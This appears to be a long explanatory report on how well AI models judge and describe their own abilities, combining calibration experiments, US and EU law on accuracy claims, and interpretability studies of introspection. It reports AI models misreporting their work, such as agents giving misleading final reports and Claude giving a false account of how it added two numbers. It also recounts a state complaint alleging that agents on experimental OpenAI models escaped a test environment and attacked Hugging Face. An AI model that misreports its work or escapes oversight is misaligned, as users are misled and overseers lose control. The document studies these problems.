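GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour as the failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its discrimination had not improved. It simply refused more often, and because its existing ranking was better than chance, the contracts it refused were mostly ones it would have failed. If a model accepts 70% of the contracts it can do and 30% of those it cannot, it earns

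0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30 = $0.20 per offer.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. But even after seeing the results of eight contracts, all the models still forecast success more than half the time on average.

The test may overstate how well the models predict their own success. For most models, the researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Customers also bring many tasks of medium difficulty, which a model completes on some attempts but not others, and success on those is harder to predict.

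Barkan and colleagues then asked whether the bad decisions came from bad reasoning about risk or from bad forecasts. Someone who is indifferent to risk should accept a $1 bet whenever the chance of winning is above 50%. The researchers found that each model behaved as though it had a cut-off, accepting almost every contract with a forecast above it and refusing almost every one below. The cut-off could vary with the profit *w* the model had made so far. At the cut-off *p*, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so

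*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value that the agent places on each level of profit. Using this equation, the researchers worked out a value function for each model, and all of the functions showed some aversion to risk. The models wanted better than even odds before they accepted.

Suppose a model has a cut-off of 70% and forecasts an 80% chance of completing a contract that it would actually complete 45% of the time. By its own estimate, the contract is worth 0.80 − 0.20 = $0.60, so accepting is sensible. The contract is actually worth 0.45 − 0.55 = −$0.10. The model would decide well if given accurate forecasts.

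The evidence for rationality is somewhat weaker than it looks. The researchers' check that every value function rises with profit adds little, because the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0 and 1. The stronger evidence is how consistently the models kept to their cut-offs. A model's stated confidence predicted what it then chose, which is some evidence that the confidence was more than a figure of speech. But the model wrote its forecast and then its decision in the same short reply, so the decision may partly have followed from the number it had just written.

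### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues expected models to predict the outcome of a task better partway through than before starting, as people usually do. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported fault in existing software, and allowed up to 70 tool uses per task. After each tool use, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the fault, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

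Most models did not improve as expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less so. In four of the ten configurations tested, the final estimates ranked the tasks significantly better than the estimates after the first step. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their ranking. But their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail, and the early gain disappeared. Models that reasoned before answering were no better than those that did not.

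Discrimination is also harder to measure when forecasts come from different points in a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) studied agents in a simulated household, where successful and failed attempts differ in length. If a researcher pools the forecasts from every step, a rule that uses only the step number, and rates success as more likely at early steps than at late ones, can predict success as well as or better than an agent's own confidence. In one trial, a small Qwen model gave a 50% forecast before its first step on every task, so those forecasts could not distinguish the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. Barkan and colleagues compared forecasts made at the same step of different tasks, so differences in step number could not have produced their results.

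An early forecast may also concern a plan that the agent later drops. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined agents that do long online research and often abandon one line of search for another. An agent with low confidence partway through could still succeed with its next line of search, and one with high confidence could still fail.

### Confidence in an answer and in an ability

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Suppose a model answers a certain tax question correctly 70% of the time. If a user asks how likely the model is to answer that question correctly on any given attempt, the right reply is 70%. But if the user asks about an answer already on the screen, a perfectly informed reply would be 100% or 0%, because that answer is either right or wrong.

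Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call agreement with the single answer response calibration and agreement with the 70% capability calibration. They write *μᵢ* for the probability that a fresh answer to question *i* is correct, and *sᵢ* for the stated confidence. The Brier score for capability compares these two numbers:

capability Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*sᵢ* − *μᵢ*)².

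They also proved how this relates to the ordinary score, which compares confidence with the result of one attempt:

capability Brier score = expected ordinary Brier score − (1/*N*) Σ *μᵢ*(1 − *μᵢ*).

The last term measures the luck of the individual attempt. In the tax example, a model that correctly says 70% has an expected ordinary score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The luck term is also 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the capability score is zero, as it should be for a perfect forecast. Someone who runs each task once cannot tell how much of a poor Brier score comes from bad forecasting and how much from luck. Average overconfidence over more than a thousand tasks is more reliable, because good and bad luck largely cancel out.

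The distinction matters in practice when a user can try again. Yang, Wu and colleagues predicted how often Qwen3-8B would solve a mathematics problem at least once in several attempts. They based one set of predictions on perfect knowledge of whether a single answer was right, and another on an imperfect estimate of *μᵢ*. A small statistical model made this estimate from Qwen's internal activations before it answered. For 64 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.154 using perfect knowledge of one answer and 0.013 using the estimate of *μᵢ*.

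When a bookkeeping assistant says "I can do this reliably" before it has produced any accounts, the statement can only be about an ability. Because the statement covers a kind of task and *μᵢ* covers only one question, it should be compared with the average of *μᵢ* over accounts like the customer's. Whether the finished accounts are right is a separate question, which the customer needs answered once the assistant is done.

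### Training a model to know its limits

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

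People still cite that paper as evidence that models know their limits, but it tested models under different conditions from those in which customers now use assistants. Its models answered short questions, whereas an agent may take dozens of steps, any of which can go wrong. A trained predictor attached to a model also differs from a sentence that a chatbot writes about itself.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tested the idea again on six open models that are small by current standards (1.7 to 14 billion parameters). Before attempting each question, a model had to choose whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model. Without training for this choice, the models rarely handed questions over. Two untrained Qwen models chose to attempt all 722 programming problems, although they solved only 56% and 68% of them on a single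 attempt. Changing the instructions did not make the choices reliable.

Before training, the researchers measured what each model could do by sampling five answers to every question. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one of the five was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then tried two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the correct choice, sometimes with an explanation attached. In reinforcement learning, the model made its own choice and received a reward of +1 if that choice matched its measured ability and −1 if it did not.

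They scored the choices by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "solve" and "hand over" equal weight, so a model cannot do well by always attempting the question. Reinforcement learning raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. It gave the best results in most comparisons.

Models trained to output only the correct choice kept, on average, about 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while reinforcement learning left performance about the same. The same parameters produce both the self-assessment and the solution, so training that changes one can change the other. A model damaged in this way may have been trained to describe an ability it no longer has.

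The results also include a model that was right on average but poor at telling which questions it could solve. After one form of fine-tuning, a Qwen model chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct. It would have done better by attempting every question, which would have made 81.8% of its choices correct. After reinforcement learning, 87.8% were correct.

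Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely learned which problems are hard for everybody. They compared each trained model's choices on the programming problems with its own success rate and with that of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The choices correlated with the model's own success at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success, but with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the model's own. This contrasts with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' untrained self-descriptions are mostly general knowledge about AI. Training a model on its own results seems to give it some information about itself, although the correlations are modest.

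For a customer, the standard of "solvable" in mathematics was generous, because one right answer in five attempts was enough. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of meeting that standard, so the training would usually have taught it to take on a problem that it fails four times out of five. A developer would have to require more correct answers before using the method to decide when an assistant may call itself reliable. The developer would also need to show that the method works on long tasks, since all of these questions called for a single answer or a short program that software could check.

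### Why models are overconfident

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues blamed hallucination on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure still gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so a developer that selects models by their test scores will favour those that guess. They proposed telling models how sure they must be before they answer and penalising errors accordingly. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is exactly 90% sure gains nothing on average by answering (0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0).

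This explains well why a model would answer when it should decline. It explains less directly why a model outputs 90% when asked for a percentage and an honest number would carry no penalty. A habit of answering without showing doubt might carry over to forecasts, but that is a further assumption.

Training on human ratings may have a more direct effect. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that expressed high confidence, whatever their quality. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 similarly found that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before this stage of training and less so after it.

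Models may also lack information about their own results, because they usually start each conversation with no record of how earlier attempts went. The experiments partly support this explanation. Reinforcement learning on measured results improved the choices in Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues' study, and some of the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract test became less overconfident when they could see their failures. But GPT-4.1 hardly learned from the same kind of record, so missing information cannot be the only cause.

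Without such a record, a model has to base its forecast on the task description and what it has learned about AI systems in general. That would fit the results in *Blind Spots*, where models lowered their forecasts too little on harder tasks. These causes can operate together, and no experiment here measures how much each contributes.

### How often current models guess

The most recent figures for leading models measure guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. It publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

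incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only in part.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. On the test's earlier version, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

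A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and readers can use the two figures to estimate what a user would see.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partial | Incorrect as a share of correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
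| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gave about four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on whether the user can easily check an answer.

Some tests now penalise guessing, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions a 10% weight in the firm's overall index and a low hallucination rate 5%. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions and would guess correctly on one in ten of the rest. If it guessed instead of declining to answer, its accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%, which would add 0.4 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 0% to 100%, and it would lose 5 points.

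A low rate of guessing about facts does not establish that a model judges its own abilities well. The factual test records whether a model answers or declines, not how likely it thinks it is to complete a piece of work. A model could decline every obscure question and still overestimate its chance of reconciling 300 transactions, because noticing that a fact is missing is different from foreseeing a slip in the fortieth step. It could also guess freely because its instructions demand an answer, yet estimate its chance of success accurately when asked. Reports on finished work need a separate test. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had not read every file they were asked to review gave a misleading final report 80.4% of the time.

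## Published accuracy figures that tell half the truth

An accuracy figure can be correct for the test that produced it and still mislead a buyer whose work differs from the test. Companies that test their models often advertise the results, and buyers reasonably trust a measured percentage more than a chatbot's "I'm confident". US authorities have acted against two companies, Workado and Pieces Technologies, over the accuracy figures in their advertising. Neither case concerned statements by a model, but a deployer can have its chatbot repeat the same kind of figure, and a chatbot can contradict a figure its developer has published.

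### A 98% claim for an AI detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. For about a year, it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The buyers were mainly marketers, students and other writers.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. The students trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and gave it a name that included the words "academic detector". They tested it on academic text, on other text and on a mixture, and published all the results. Workado advertised the result for academic text and ran no tests on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted.

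On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy figure was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's press release called 53% the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", but accuracy also counts the human-written texts that the model classified correctly. If half the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model must have classified 95.8% of the human texts correctly, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. The 95.8% matters most to a freelance writer who fears a false accusation, and the 53.2% to a marketer who wants to know whether a search engine will notice AI-written copy.

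Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC's commissioners approved the final order 3-0. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025 and in force for 20 years, bars Workado from claiming that its detectors are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes the claim. The company must keep its test data and any documents explaining why the data suit the tool's expected uses. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement, but the order includes no fine or refund.

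Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and it declined. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website, but the final order does not include it. As a result, customers may see only the percentage in a future claim, while the FTC can inspect the evidence behind it.

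### Fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company and said that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate", which Troutman Pepper (2024) give as less than 0.001% and less than 1 per 100,000. These are the same number. The attorney general's investigation found the company's figures "likely inaccurate", but the announcement did not include a rate of its own.

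Pieces denied breaking Texas's law on deceptive trade practices. It told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. To end the dispute, the two sides filed an assurance of voluntary compliance for court approval in late August 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). The settlement therefore did not determine whether the advertised rate was true.

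WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that for five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must either define the measure and explain the calculation or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about limitations it knows of or could reasonably discover.

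These terms suit the claim because "severe hallucination" has no settled meaning. A hospital cannot tell whether any wrong dose counts as severe, or only one that could kill. Nor can it tell whether the 100,000 refers to summaries or to individual statements. If it refers to statements, and each summary contains 50, about one summary in 2,000 would contain a severe error. A doctor who read the figure as a rate per summary would then underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50, even if Pieces had calculated it correctly.

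### Where silence ends and a half-truth begins

Under section 529 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a half-truth is a fraudulent misrepresentation if the speaker knows or believes that the missing qualification makes it materially misleading. One of the Restatement's examples is a prospectus that correctly reports a company's assets, bonds and earnings but omits its short-term debts.

The US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary rented out storage tanks, some for a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit for ships' fuel that threatened demand for this oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that securities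 regulations required Macquarie to disclose the threat to demand and that its silence was therefore fraud.

The Court unanimously held that pure omissions do not violate the part of the securities fraud rule at issue, which prohibits false statements and omissions that make other statements misleading. An investor suing over an omission has to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. The Court compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert.

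A half-truth may consist of very few words. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager in Massachusetts who died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents alleged that many of the staff lacked the required qualifications or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, using codes for particular kinds of therapy and identification numbers for particular job titles. The Supreme Court held that these bills were misleading half-truths because anyone reading them would probably conclude that qualified people had provided the treatment.

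*Macquarie* interprets a securities rule and *Escobar* interprets a statute against defrauding the government, so either would apply to a chatbot only by analogy. On that analogy, a company has made a pure omission if it publishes no accuracy figure and its chatbot does not mention accuracy. Once the company advertises "95% accurate", it has to include the qualifications a reader needs. A chatbot's answer can also be a half-truth, for example if a user asks what kinds of invoice it can read and it lists the kinds it reads well without mentioning that it often misreads handwriting.

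A company can still break the law by saying nothing about a dangerous weakness in its product. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC decided that a manufacturer's failure to warn farmers about fuel spurting from its tractors was not deceptive but was unfair, which is a separate violation of the same statute. A company that stays silent may also face a product liability claim for failure to warn.

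### How 95% can hide 60%

Suppose a company tests its invoice-reading assistant on 1,000 invoices and advertises the overall result.

| Type of invoice | Tested | Read correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Handwritten | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

A builders' merchant receives 200 handwritten invoices a month from small suppliers. Based on the advertised accuracy, the merchant expects the assistant to misread about 10 of them, but it misreads about 80.

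An overall figure is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by the group's share of the test:

overall accuracy = (0.9 × 0.989) + (0.1 × 0.60) ≈ 0.95.

If the overall figure is 95%, a group of tasks with 60% accuracy can make up at most one-eighth of the test, even if the assistant gets everything else right. But the assistant could fail every task in a group that makes up 5% of the test. A buyer can therefore learn a good deal from the overall figure about the most common tasks in the test, but almost nothing about rare ones. The company can also raise the figure without improving the assistant. Adding 2,000 more typed invoices to the test would raise it to about 97.6%, but the assistant would be no better at reading handwriting.

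Whether "95% accurate" is a half-truth depends partly on what the company knew. A company that had separated the two results and was selling to builders' merchants would struggle to deny knowing that the average was misleading. If it never separated them, it may lack the knowledge that section 529 requires, but a claimant could still argue negligence.

The company has some reasonable defences. One hundred handwritten invoices are a small sample, and the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Every product also does badly on some group of tasks, and listing them all could bury the important ones, as the Supreme Court feared in *TSC*. A sensible rule would require the company to disclose weak results only on tasks that it markets the product for or that a particular buyer asks about. That would include the merchant's invoices but not a rare use such as reading a medieval charter.

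A figure may also describe a different version of the model from the one in use. In OpenAI's missing-chart test, for example, GPT-5.2 gave deceptive answers much more often than GPT-5.1, especially when the answer format was strict. A deployer that kept quoting the GPT-5.1 figure after updating its product to GPT-5.2 would have understated the problem. Even the GPT-5.2 figure would mislead if it came from the test with a flexible format and the deployer's instructions required a strict one. Under section 551 of the Restatement, a party to a business transaction who learns that an earlier statement has become misleading must take reasonable care to correct it before the other party acts.

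### Evidence before the claim

A claimant who alleges a half-truth has to show that the omission misled. Advertising law also requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, as the FTC decided in a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment Un-Burn. This requirement resembles the implied basis of an opinion in *Omnicare*, but it also applies to flat statements of fact. An advertiser that lacks adequate evidence when it makes a claim can break the rule even if the claim later proves true.

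How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the Pfizer factors, which the FTC restated in a 1984 policy statement: the type of claim, the type of product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. An advertiser that states or implies a particular level of support, for example with the words "tests prove", must have at least that much. A figure as exact as 98.3% implies that it was measured, and Workado's figure did come from a measurement, but one made on the wrong kind of text.

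Very low error rates need a great deal of evidence. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independently chosen outputs is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If severe errors occur at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing none falls to 5% only after about 300,000 outputs. A company that wanted to be 95% confident that its rate was lower would therefore have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. At five minutes per output, a clinician would need 25,000 hours to check them.

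The Pfizer factors include the cost of evidence, so a company could argue that it shouldn't be expected to produce this much evidence. That argument is weak for a hospital product, because a mistake could injure a patient and the company could make a weaker claim instead. About 3,000 outputs without a severe error would support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain one.

The same duty could apply to a model's statements about itself. If a chatbot told a user "I read handwriting with 95% accuracy", and a court or the FTC treated that sentence as the company's own claim, the company would need evidence for it. As with the bookkeeping assistant, the company can give the model its measured figures and instruct it not to offer others.

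### What the EU will require companies to declare

The *Macquarie* rule gives companies a reason to say nothing about a weakness. The European Union's AI Act limits their ability to stay silent about high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 15, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

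If a recruitment system reads handwritten applications poorly, its provider would probably have to disclose this in the instructions. But the instructions are for the organisation that deploys the system, so an applicant may never see them. Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, and neither is an ordinary invoice reader.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

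### What the states allege against OpenAI

Several US states are suing OpenAI over claims broader than a single percentage. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, naming the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and able to do complex work while knowing that it often gave false or dangerous information. The examples include advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in the user's pocket.

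Florida alleges that these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. This is a half-truth argument, which OpenAI could answer by pointing to the general warning in the chat window. Florida's separate fraud claim is based on OpenAI's statements that safety is central to its mission and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The state pleads that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but only "knew" fits fraud, since "should have known" describes negligence.

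OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as undecided.

Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October with separate suits under their consumer-protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Texas has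 brought a similar suit against OpenAI and Altman, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports.

California's suit, filed in November, concerns how OpenAI tests its models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI gave its assurances after it knew of earlier escapes, the state could argue that they were also half-truths.

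### Whether any state relies on ChatGPT's own words

Most of these allegations concern what OpenAI and its executives said. But in part of its deceptive practices claim, Florida alleges that the defendants falsely presented ChatGPT as humanlike, based on the chatbot's "first-person pronouns, emotive language, and other anthropomorphic features". This treats the model's output as OpenAI's representation, although the complaint does not explain the attribution in detail.

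The allegation is weak in its broadest form, because nearly every chatbot uses "I" and a user who knows it is software is not obviously misled by a pronoun. Florida answers that young users may not fully understand the difference between a chatbot and a person, and that even people who know they are talking to a machine may believe it is aware. The argument is stronger for emotive language, since grammar does not require a chatbot to call itself a user's friend.

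Florida's complaint also alleges that ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking, who later died by suicide, that it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, but did not do so. It further alleges that ChatGPT told Allan Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his mathematical theory further, and that he bought one immediately. OpenAI could check whether ChatGPT was able to alert the authorities, and the statement to Brooks led directly to a purchase. Either statement would make a more precise misrepresentation claim than the use of "I", but Florida mentions them only in its account of the facts, not in its list of deceptive representations.

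### When the company admits a limitation and the model denies it

Florida also relies on OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model may give advice on committing crimes when it receives unsafe requests. The state cites this as evidence that OpenAI has known of the danger for years. A company's disclosure of a limitation can therefore become evidence against it, and the problem is worse if its model tells users the opposite.

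Suppose the company behind the invoice reader publishes the full table of results, including the 60% for handwriting. The merchant, who has not seen the table, asks the assistant whether it has trouble with handwritten invoices, and it replies, "No, I read them as accurately as typed ones." That answer is false, so the merchant does not need to argue that it was a half-truth. The company would have to argue that its published table protects it.

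In a fraud case, the published table of accuracy figures probably would not defeat the merchant's claim. Under section 540 of the Restatement, a person may rely on a fraudulent statement even if an investigation would have shown it was false. The merchant would lose on reliance only if they knew the truth or the falsehood was obvious. The table could help the company more in a negligence case, because section 552A bars a claimant whose own reliance was careless. A large firm whose purchasing department had received the table might well lose on that ground. A small merchant who asked the product a direct question would have a better case, much as Jake Moffatt did when Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the page it linked to.

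The table also helps the merchant prove negligence, because the company had already written the correct answer and could have put it in the assistant's prompt with almost no effort. As with the bookkeeping assistant, proving fraud would also require evidence of what the company knew about the assistant's answers.

If courts used published limitations only as evidence against companies, lawyers would advise companies to publish fewer of them, and under *Macquarie* omitting them would often be lawful. Courts can reduce this risk by also treating publication as evidence of care when the company has taken reasonable steps to make its model's answers match the published limitations.

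A company can check those steps before launch by asking the model about each published limitation in many different wordings. If the model answers all 300 representative questions about a limitation correctly, the company can be about 95% confident that the model denies the limitation less than 1% of the time. If 60 of the 300 answers deny the limitation and the company launches anyway, the company knows both that the limitation exists and that the model often denies it. That knowledge is much stronger evidence of recklessness than the published table alone.

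## Experiments on whether models can describe their own workings

A company can check its model's claims to users about how well it reads handwriting against its own test results, but it seldom has a record of how the model reached a particular answer. Researchers at Anthropic obtained such a record for a simple sum, and it contradicted the model's explanation.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Inside the model, the researchers found two calculations running in parallel, neither of which carried a 1. One produced a total of about 92. The other produced only the last digit, using the memorised fact that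 a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

### How the researchers traced the sum

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. An artificial neuron usually plays a part in many unrelated tasks, so researchers can learn little from its activity. The Anthropic team therefore trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's computation with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. To learn what the arithmetic features did, the team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other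 in 9.

The team then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features influenced one another as the model worked out the answer. They drew another for the conversation in which Claude claimed to have carried the 1. The same features had produced the 95 there, so the model had not switched to the school method.

An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The researchers tested such hypotheses by changing features inside Claude and observing its output. For example, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also helps Claude predict dates in academic citations. One journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature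 supplies the last digit.

The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. They chose the addition case because the method worked on it. The case is good evidence that Claude's explanation of this sum was wrong, but it doesn't show how often such explanations are wrong.

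The researchers think the mismatch arises because a model learns to add and learns to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts its calculations until the answers are right, whatever method that produces. The model learns to explain addition by imitating its training data, where people describe carrying the 1, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

### What would count as introspection

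A model's report about its own workings counts as introspection if it is accurate, if the state it describes caused the report, and if an outside observer could not have obtained the same information equally well. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails because it is inaccurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" to show why a report must also depend on the state it describes. The statement is accurate, but the model may make it only because its developer trained it to, without inspecting anything.

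People know whether they are hungry without watching what they do, an advantage over outside observers that philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a case in which a model seemed to have such access but did not. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Later researchers gave the first model's text to a different model, which could infer the temperature just as well. The first model had apparently judged the temperature from the style of its own writing.

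Introspective accuracy, how often a model's reports match what measurement shows, is easier to achieve than introspection. A company could train a model to describe its method of addition correctly, and most users would not care whether the model had inspected its own workings. But reports that do not depend on the facts of each case can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the cases that matter. Suppose a lender's model refuses 1,000 applications, 900 because of low income and 100 because of the applicant's postcode. If it gives income as the reason every time, its introspective accuracy is 90%, but it misinforms all 100 people refused because of their postcode.

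### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by comparing how well two models predicted the first model's behaviour. They trained the first to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second letter of its reply would be if asked to continue a list of animals. They trained the second on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model's predictions relied only on its training examples, the second model's should have been equally accurate.

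The second model predicted the first model's behaviour less accurately than the first model did, even when the second was the stronger one. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra examples did not close the gap. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on another model's answers, which changed its behaviour. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it on questions about the change.

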